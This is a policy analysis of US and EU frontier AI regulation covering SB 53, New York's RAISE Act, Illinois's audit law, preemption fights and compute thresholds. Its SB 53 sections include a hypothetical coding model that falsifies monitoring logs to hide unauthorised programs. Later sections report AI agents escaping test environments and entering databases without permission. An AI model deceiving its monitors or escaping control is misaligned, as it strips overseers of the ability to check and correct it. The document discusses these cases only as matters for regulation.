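Winter and Bullock say their package would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. One of their examples is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024, which the government dropped after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. They describe the burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months, though they also mention that the rule covered internal safety tests and the protection of model weights. The law firm Akin Gump gives a fuller account in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Every quarter, developers would have had to notify the bureau of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and of very large computing clusters, including their plans for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them further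 questions.

Answering such questions would take some work, but it would hardly slow a company spending billions of dollars a quarter on computing. The companies concerned did not object to the basic idea of reporting, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes. Outside estimates of the cost are not much help. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, warns in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* that AI laws in general could cost the economy billions of dollars, but it also calls estimates of compliance costs notoriously unreliable.

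The claim that the package would impose a negligible burden is also partly conditional. Winter and Bullock say audits would be a small burden if legislators designed them well and protected trade secrets, and they accept that badly designed reporting duties could harm innovation. Keeping the burden small becomes harder as the package moves from reports to audits.

Their other claim about costs is much bolder and explains the word "radical" in the title. They say preserving options justifies "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". They argue that if a measure has a 5% chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history, the expected benefit would repay the money a thousand times over.

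Whether a programme is worth its cost depends on the size of its effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that the arrival of transformative AI is worth $100 trillion. A programme with a 5% chance of improving the outcome by 0.1% is worth 0.05 × 0.001 × $100 trillion, or $5 billion. If the possible improvement is only 0.001%, the programme is worth $50 million, which is less than many government programmes cost. There are also few experts to hire, and a president or party that uses political capital on one measure has less for the next.

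Nobody is close to testing the limit yet. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, which is less than 1% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times what the US government gives CAISI. A much more modest argument than Winter and Bullock's would justify a large increase in CAISI's funding.

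### The risk of giving governments more power

Three of the four objections in the essay concern what governments might do with their new capacity. The first is that officials who can regulate will want to, and may act too early or unwisely. Winter and Bullock reply that keeping regulators weak is a poor way to prevent bad regulation, and that elected politicians should supervise them instead. They add that information duties, testing and better hiring do not lend themselves to abuse. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* also supports building capacity, but warns that a government that can monitor and control in detail how people use an essential technology may end up violating their rights.

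Flexible rules also raise a worry about democracy, because voters have less control over an agency than over Congress. Letting agencies skip public comment on new rules would save time but remove one of the public's few chances to object. Winter and Bullock would limit what Congress delegates and keep agencies answerable to it and to the White House. They also think an unprepared government is more likely to do something drastic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has predicted that the US government will suddenly take over the development of advanced AI in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. Better preparation would give elected leaders other choices, though it would also make such a takeover easier to carry out.

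Governments may also deliberately use their capacity to entrench themselves or punish opponents. Winter and Bullock take this danger seriously, partly because of a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. In their view, the government appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for its lawful negotiating position. Yet they can imagine a real emergency in which officials would need the same powers. They suggest requiring governments to use AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their package.

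White House supervision is less reassuring if the White House is the source of the abuse. A reader of Bullock's July article noted that the Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC has often acted as the main technology regulator, and the reader doubted that agencies could keep expert staff and test ideas openly under those conditions.

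The replies to these objections also weaken the case for the package. Its measures are relatively safe from abuse because most give the government information and staff, and few give it power to act. If a dangerous model appeared, officials might understand the problem quickly but still need Congress to pass a new law before they could stop the release. Winter and Bullock themselves describe Congress as very slow to pass laws. They recommend if-then rules, which could help if Congress passed them beforehand, but their list of measures does not specify the triggers or responses.

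### Five criteria for low-regret measures

The Institute for Progress takes a more selective approach. Its August 2026 report responds to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The institute wasn't sure that pacing would be worthwhile, but it thought the government should prepare for the possibility. It chose 23 measures using five criteria. Fist, Khan and colleagues called them low-regret in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version for the economics blog Noahpinion. Like Winter and Bullock's package, the measures cover transparency, testing and security, but they also include chip export controls, faster construction of data centres and technology for verifying international agreements.

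The institute says its measures meet all five criteria, but it doesn't score each measure separately. The table applies the criteria to two of the measures.

| Criterion | More money and staff for CAISI | Tighter controls on chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm | Passes, since it restricts no development | Doubtful, since the same chips have many harmless uses |
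| Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible | Passes | Slows it in China, but may leave more chips for other countries |
| Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous | Passes, since the staff could work on other AI risks | Depends on the value of a US lead and on China's response |
| Avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage | Passes, if careless companies can't avoid testing | Doubtful, since it affects careful and careless Chinese companies alike |
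| Avoid creating a regulator that officials or companies are likely to misuse | Probably passes | Needs no new regulator, but relies on licensing decisions that are open to lobbying |

The institute suggests 184 staff for CAISI. It also wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior official, place staff inside AI companies and pay those companies for safety research. These arrangements could bring CAISI uncomfortably close to the companies it is supposed to judge, but it would have no power to block their products. Even if automated AI research never caused serious harm, the government would still have staff who could test models for help with hacking or biological weapons, so the proposal comes close to easily meeting the standard for a policy that keeps options open.

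The institute's main argument for chip controls is that a larger lead over China would give American companies time to be careful. It also argues that chips are scarce, so each one sold to China is one fewer for American users. Both arguments mostly concern benefits to the United States, whereas the first criterion is whether a measure targets only dangerous development. Recent licensing decisions are another reason for doubt. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe how the government agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip to approved Chinese customers after Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for months. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Tighter controls may still be good policy, but listing them alongside CAISI's budget does not make them low-regret.

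The criteria are also weaker than the label "low-regret" suggests. They mainly limit the harm a measure could do, especially if the feared dangers never appear. None tests how much the measure would help if AI progress were fast, so even doing nothing would pass all five.

### Preemption before a federal law

Winter and Bullock think that the federal government should eventually be the main regulator of frontier AI, and that Congress will have to preempt some state laws. They object to preempting those laws before Congress has decided what should replace them. State transparency laws are their second choice after a single federal law. If Congress preempted the state laws without passing a federal one, there would be no transparency requirement. Because Congress passes so few laws, it would be unlikely to reverse the preemption or pass a federal requirement soon.

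Their example is the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Republicans put into President Trump's tax and spending bill in 2025. The House passed a simple ban, but senators led by Ted Cruz revised it to fit the Senate's rules, as the legal blog Inside Privacy explains in *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. Their version made the ban a condition of federal broadband money. According to Insurance Journal (2025), a state that regulated AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund, but Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the wording put $42 billion at risk, according to the committee's release *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Winter and Bullock note that the last version would have lasted five years and exempted "generally applicable" laws, though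 it was unclear which laws that meant.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it. Opponents of the moratorium included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. But the vote probably exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption, since even Cruz, who had spent weeks revising the moratorium, voted to remove it.

President Trump then tried to do much the same without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register), called for one "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace 50 conflicting state ones. Until that standard existed, a Justice Department task force would challenge state AI laws in court, and states with "onerous" laws would lose some of their broadband money. The order also directed officials to draft a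 federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws but leave states free to protect children and decide how their own agencies use AI. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for such a law, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power*, 2026).

An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Justice Department set up its task force in January, but by May the Commerce Department had not finished the list of onerous laws that was due within 90 days, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The order may still have discouraged states. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it but before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast,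 a technology policy news site, reported this in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) and noted that no federal attempt to override state laws in the previous year had been a statute.

Supporters of a single standard have a reasonable case. According to the executive order, 50 sets of rules are especially hard on start-ups, and some states in effect regulate companies beyond their borders. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they can collect to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also fears that states will define AI products differently, and that small firms will pull out of states where compliance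 costs too much.

The association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Nearly all of the saving is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on the association's own assumptions. The count covers AI bills of every kind, whereas Winter and Bullock are concerned with the development of frontier models, which they described in April 2026 as almost entirely unregulated in the United States. They thought conflicting state rules were still an almost entirely hypothetical problem for these models.

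Waiting could also close off the option of a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, has argued that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws. Winter and Bullock reply that Congress can always preempt state laws later. That is legally true, but they also say Congress would struggle to undo a moratorium because it passes so few laws, and the same difficulty would slow later preemption.

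Their partial answer is that Congress usually preempts state laws in the same bill that creates a federal rule, so it could pass a federal transparency requirement and override the state versions together. Developers would then have one set of rules, and the public would not be left with none. The details would still be contentious. In November 2026, the sponsor of one House bill proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. This would protect the strictest state laws, but companies could still face different rules in different states.

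## What frontier AI transparency laws require

The state laws that Congress might override are very similar. Legislators in New York and Illinois took most of their definitions from California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The California law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). All three laws make developers publish safety documents and report dangerous incidents to a state office. Illinois will also make the largest developers hire independent auditors. The EU's AI Act goes further and lets officials take a model off the market.

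### The reasoning of the California report

Newsom's experts had recommended much of this in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify". The state should draw on developers' expertise, because they know far more about their models than any government does, but it also needs ways to check their claims. The industry had no settled norms for disclosure. Outsiders knew little about where developers got their data, how they secured their models, what tests they ran before release or what effects the models had afterwards.

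In medicine, policymakers can often ask for randomised trials, but researchers still lack rigorous methods for evaluating AI models. Bommasani and colleagues did not want to wait for better science, so they accepted a wider range of evidence, including simulations and the history of other technologies, and recommended policies that would produce more evidence. For example, if incident reports revealed a harm that an existing regulator could already deal with, the state might not need a new AI law. If no regulator had the authority, legislators would know which gap to fill.

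Even disclosure rules involve some commitment. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early policy choices can shape a technology for a long time, as they did with the internet. A threshold may be hard to replace once companies have built their procedures around it, so the experts wanted the state to be able to change both its value and what it measures.

In *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047, describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn these recommendations into law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* also presents it as a way to build evidence for later regulation. But the act relies more on trust than on verification, because it does not require outside checks of companies' claims.

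### SB 53, duty by duty

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. That count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

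Nearly everything in the act concerns catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
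- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human supervision.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

This definition is narrow. It would not normally cover mass unemployment or a cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model at every step, however much damage the attack caused.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what protections it then applies, and how it guards unreleased weights against theft. The act lets the company choose its own standards, even weak ones, but failing to follow them is a violation. The company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30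 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report contains basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results of those assessments, and how far outside evaluators took part. A company can comply even if no outside evaluators took part, as long as it says so. It can also publish the report on the day of release, which gives outsiders no time to object before people start using the model.

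The act requires a transparency report only when a model becomes available to outsiders, so a company that keeps a model for its own use does not need one. However, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office must limit access to staff who need the information.

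Frontier developers of any size have to report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
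- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 unless it led to physical or catastrophic harm.

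The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. These employees may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which the act leaves in place.

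A large developer that breaks the publication or reporting rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $1 million on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes. Damage to a company's reputation may be a stronger deterrent. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty does not apply to them.

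### An incident under SB 53

Suppose that on 1 March 2027, engineers at a large Californian developer discover that an unreleased frontier model they use to write code has falsified the logs that its monitoring software reads. It did this to hide programs it was running on company servers without permission. Nobody was testing for this behaviour, and no one has been harmed.

The company must first decide whether this is a critical safety incident. The model clearly deceived its developer to get around monitoring, but the company is also the first to judge whether the model showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it decides that the risk did not materially increase, the state may learn of the event only from a whistleblower or a quarterly summary, or not at all.

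If the company decides the event qualifies, it has until 16 March to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The report must give the date, briefly describe the event, explain why it qualifies and note that it involved internal use. The company does not have to hand over the logs or explain what caused the deception, though it may amend the report later.

The office must review the report. The office or the attorney general may then send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Members of the public cannot obtain the report under California's public records law. By January 2028 the office should have included the incident, without identifying the company, in its annual summary for the legislature and governor.

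The attorney general could sue if the company reported late, made a materially false statement about the risk or had broken its own framework. The state would learn about a dangerous model if the company complied with SB 53, but officials would need another law to inspect the model, order repairs or stop the company from using it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of disaster. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so the company in the example would have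 until 4 March. However, the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it would not cover an unreleased model used only in California.

New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services, which the large developers pay for. These developers must file a statement naming their main owners and contacts before they can develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This is closer to registration than licensing, because the office cannot turn a developer away under the act for having a dangerous model. But the office can write rules and consider further reporting duties, so New York may be able to improve its reporting system without another statute. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year.

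Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026 and the first to require independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. They describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a largely harmonised national standard in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine has the better case for now, because a developer could use essentially one framework in all three states. It could also meet all three states' incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The main difference is Illinois's audit requirement. All three states can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as their own, but Illinois will do so only if the federal rule requires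 comparable audits.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this. Companies may comply in other ways, but CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says regulators will assume that a company following the code is complying with the act. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation.

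| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 |
| Revenue test for the main duties | More than $500 million | Same | Same | None |
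| Publication | Framework and a report on each new model | Same | Same | Summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Regular reports to government | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | Same, plus a company statement every two years | Same, plus a company statement every year | Detailed report on each model |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
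| Independent check | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance | Outside testing of models, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Power to take a dangerous model off the market | No | No | No | Yes, in serious cases |

The largest gap is in enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, can demand information and, if that is not enough, evaluate a model itself. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to source code. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that it can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU could fine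 a company with $20 billion in annual turnover up to $600 million.

The European Commission describes the office's first tool of choice as "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and a company discuss its safety practices. These may solve problems faster than a formal case, but the public will find it hard to tell whether officials are being effective or lenient.

### What publishing, reporting and auditing add

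When companies publish their frameworks, researchers can compare them and journalists can notice when a company drops a promise. This is useful even if the state has few specialists. But companies can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, provided they explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers of a summary also cannot tell what the company left out.

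A confidential report can include facts that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. Officials who receive reports from several companies may also notice a pattern that no single company can see. The EU relies heavily on confidential reports. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, normally requires a company to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the European market. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. By contrast, unless there is an incident, California's officials receive very little non-public information about a released model.

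A Model Report must justify the company's decision that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer be. It must include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and outline how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report at least every six months. A regulator could use these reports to challenge the company's reasoning, whereas a California transparency report may show readers little more than the company's conclusions.

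The code also requires more information about incidents. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if no one is hurt. It must first describe the chain of events and later analyse the cause. The log-tampering example might count only as a near miss, but it could still require the company to update the Model Report for a similar model already on sale in Europe.

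This material is useful only if officials can understand it. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter recommended that the AI Office expand its safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that no one there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

Publishing and reporting both depend on companies telling the truth. SB 53 and its counterparts prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but officials may have no way to detect one. Whistleblowers and auditors can help. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depends on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess whether the company has substantially complied and whether its internal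 controls work. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety procedures to showing that they work. But the state receives only the redacted report, so the auditor may know more than officials do. Auditors also check each company against its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

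Auditing a company's procedures is different from testing its models. The EU code requires companies to have qualified outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, and suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A company can skip outside testing if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for evaluators and found none. In the log-tampering example, an Illinois auditor might find that the company had not monitored its model as promised, while an outside evaluator might have discovered the model's tendency to deceive before it tampered with the logs.

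### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different way to decide who should have these duties. They argue that frontier rules should apply to large AI developers as companies, rather than model by model. A company might qualify by spending more than a set amount on AI research and development in a year. Regulators would then examine how the whole company managed its risks, much as bank supervisors examine a whole bank and not only its individual loans.

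One argument for company-wide rules is that training compute is a weak measure of danger. A developer can make a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, which does not count as training. Some risks also arise before release, for example when a company uses a model for its own research or fails to protect its technical secrets. A company-wide rule could cover these activities without making officials decide which model caused which risk. It would also spare universities and small firms that occasionally train a large model.

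SB 53's main duties depend on a company's revenue, and the framework it requires has to cover internal governance and the internal use of models. But the act covers a company only if it has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, and even then most of the rules do not apply to its more efficient models below that threshold. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year fell below the threshold. A start-up could also spend billions of dollars of investors' money on frontier research before its revenue reached $500 million and the main duties applied.

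A spending test would catch that start-up, but it could miss a smaller company that built a dangerous model cheaply. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law. Total research spending would still be a better guide than the cost of one training run. The low figure for DeepSeek's final run, for example, leaves out what the company spent on earlier experiments, staff and chips. But outsiders cannot easily verify a private company's research budget, and the company would have some freedom to decide which expenses to count.

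A legislature could cover any company that either spends heavily on AI research or trains a model with dangerous capabilities. Large developers would then know in advance that the rules applied to them, and a small company would be covered only if its model had dangerous capabilities. Someone would still have to test the small company's model for those capabilities, and none of the three state laws requires such a test.

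## What mandatory disclosure has revealed and what it misses

By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. Anyone could read what the largest developers promised to do about catastrophic risk, but incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use went confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office's first annual summary of incidents, which would not identify companies, was due from January 2027, so the public had no official count yet.

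### The first year of SB 53

Two policy reports published in the autumn of 2026 called the law a good start. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes it as a critical first step. They note that some risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, because AI models have exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

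Their recommendations also show where the law is weak. They want California to build up the organisations that can test models and assess companies, which suggests that too few exist now. They also want the state to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, a risk that may arise inside a company long before it releases anything. Singer and his co-authors think early administrative choices will shape how California manages AI risk for years. These choices include how detailed a company's framework must be and how officials sort urgent incident reports from trivial ones.

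Several of these writers were judging their own work. Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped produce the 2025 California report on which SB 53 is based. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, who has studied the law closely, now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. He also values it as a way to hold developers to their safety commitments. AEI is usually wary of regulation, so his support suggests that disclosure has backers well beyond the groups that campaigned for SB 1047.

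Neither endorsement shows that the state can tell whether a company's disclosures are accurate. Officials can read a company's incident reports and compare its framework with its other public statements, but SB 53 gives them no power to enter the company, test its models or demand the records behind a summary. A careful official might therefore notice a broken public promise, but would struggle to discover that a risk assessment was wrong.

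Much of what the public learned about dangerous AI behaviour in 2026 came from sources other than mandatory disclosure. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other companies often disclosed their agents' escapes from test environments weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how a group of state attorneys general also had to press OpenAI for information about its July security breach. SB 53, the transparency law in the companies' home state, had therefore not given the public prompt news of serious incidents. The delays don't prove that anyone broke the law, since a company could have told California in confidence within 15 days and the public much later.

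### Powerful models below the threshold

SB 53 has a more basic gap if the most capable models do not count as frontier models. According to Kaplan's December 2026 post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of that year's Claude models fell below the act's computation threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less computation than the threshold, according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post adds that this computation includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, which SB 53 also counts.

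Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model from scratch and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is covered. If the developer finds a way to get the same capabilities with half the computation, the total falls to 5.5 × 10^25 and the model is no longer covered, although it is just as dangerous.

Some of the developer's duties still apply, because the act covers any company that has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold. Anthropic has not said which Claude models were above it. A commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that the largest, Mythos and Fable, were above the threshold and that several Opus models were not. If so, Anthropic remains a large frontier developer, but most of its duties apply only to its largest models. The table assumes the company has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

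| Duty under SB 53 | Smaller model, but the company has another above the threshold | All the company's models are below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, but it need not cover the smaller model | No |
| Publish a transparency report on release | Not for the smaller model | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Not if only the smaller model is involved | No |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Only for models above the threshold | No |
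| Provide an anonymous channel for staff | Yes, for concerns about risks from models above the threshold | No |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes, for risks from models above the threshold | No |

The act's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only dangers from a frontier model, explains most of the middle column. The rules on incidents, whistleblowers and false statements all depend on that definition, so an employee who warned about a smaller model would have to rely on other laws. As the right-hand column shows, a company could earn billions of dollars from highly capable models and owe the state nothing under SB 53.

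Anthropic still publishes safety documents for models that the act does not cover. But SB 53's supporters wanted a legal duty because companies can abandon a voluntary practice. Under the current threshold, a company that learns to train more efficiently is also freer to stop publishing.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew a similar conclusion. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), he said that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss capable models. He also said that relying on it alone had left the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. His claim about the attack is hard to check because companies usually keep such figures secret, and he said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data.

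Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although a reputation for efficiency also helps a company preparing to sell shares. The extra burden may be modest, since the EU already presumes that models above 10^25 operations pose systemic risk.

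David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the lower figure on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that it would burden smaller developers and help richer ones, and that it was about a hundred times below the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened the comparison with leading models, because some of them had evidently used less than a tenth of 10^27 operations. The burden on smaller developers is a good objection to a lower threshold for everyone, but it has much less force against Anthropic's version, which would apply only to large developers.

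California would need another statute to change SB 53's threshold, which already seemed out of date within a year of taking effect. Earlier drafts of the bill would have let the attorney general revise the definitions by issuing rules, but legislators removed that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025).

A lower compute threshold would work for a while, but better training methods would eventually make it ineffective too. Kaplan's figures suggest that other single measures can also mislead. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of finished models' capabilities. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what the finished model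 can do, how well it can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to developing new models. These tests come closer to measuring the danger, but someone has to run them before anyone knows whether the law applies. A legislature could keep a low compute threshold to decide which models need testing, and use the results to decide which need stricter rules.

### Companies that write their own standards

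The legislature knew the bill required little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, published by the nonprofit news site San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) says that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill further.

The most common complaint is that companies choose the standards the state will judge them by. Singer and his co-authors reply that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so officials who wrote the standards now might choose bad ones. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, similarly argues in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that a narrow law leaves room for experiment while giving the state data about risks as they emerge. It adds that the law's value will depend on how well the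 state carries it out. These are good reasons to leave the technical details to companies, but weaker reasons to let a company make promises so vague that it can hardly break them.

Anthropic has a voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate "frontier compliance framework" for complying with the law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 1047, says the compliance framework is the weaker of the two and has no binding provisions on Anthropic's internal use of its models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes Calvin's criticism in a longer list of complaints about the company.

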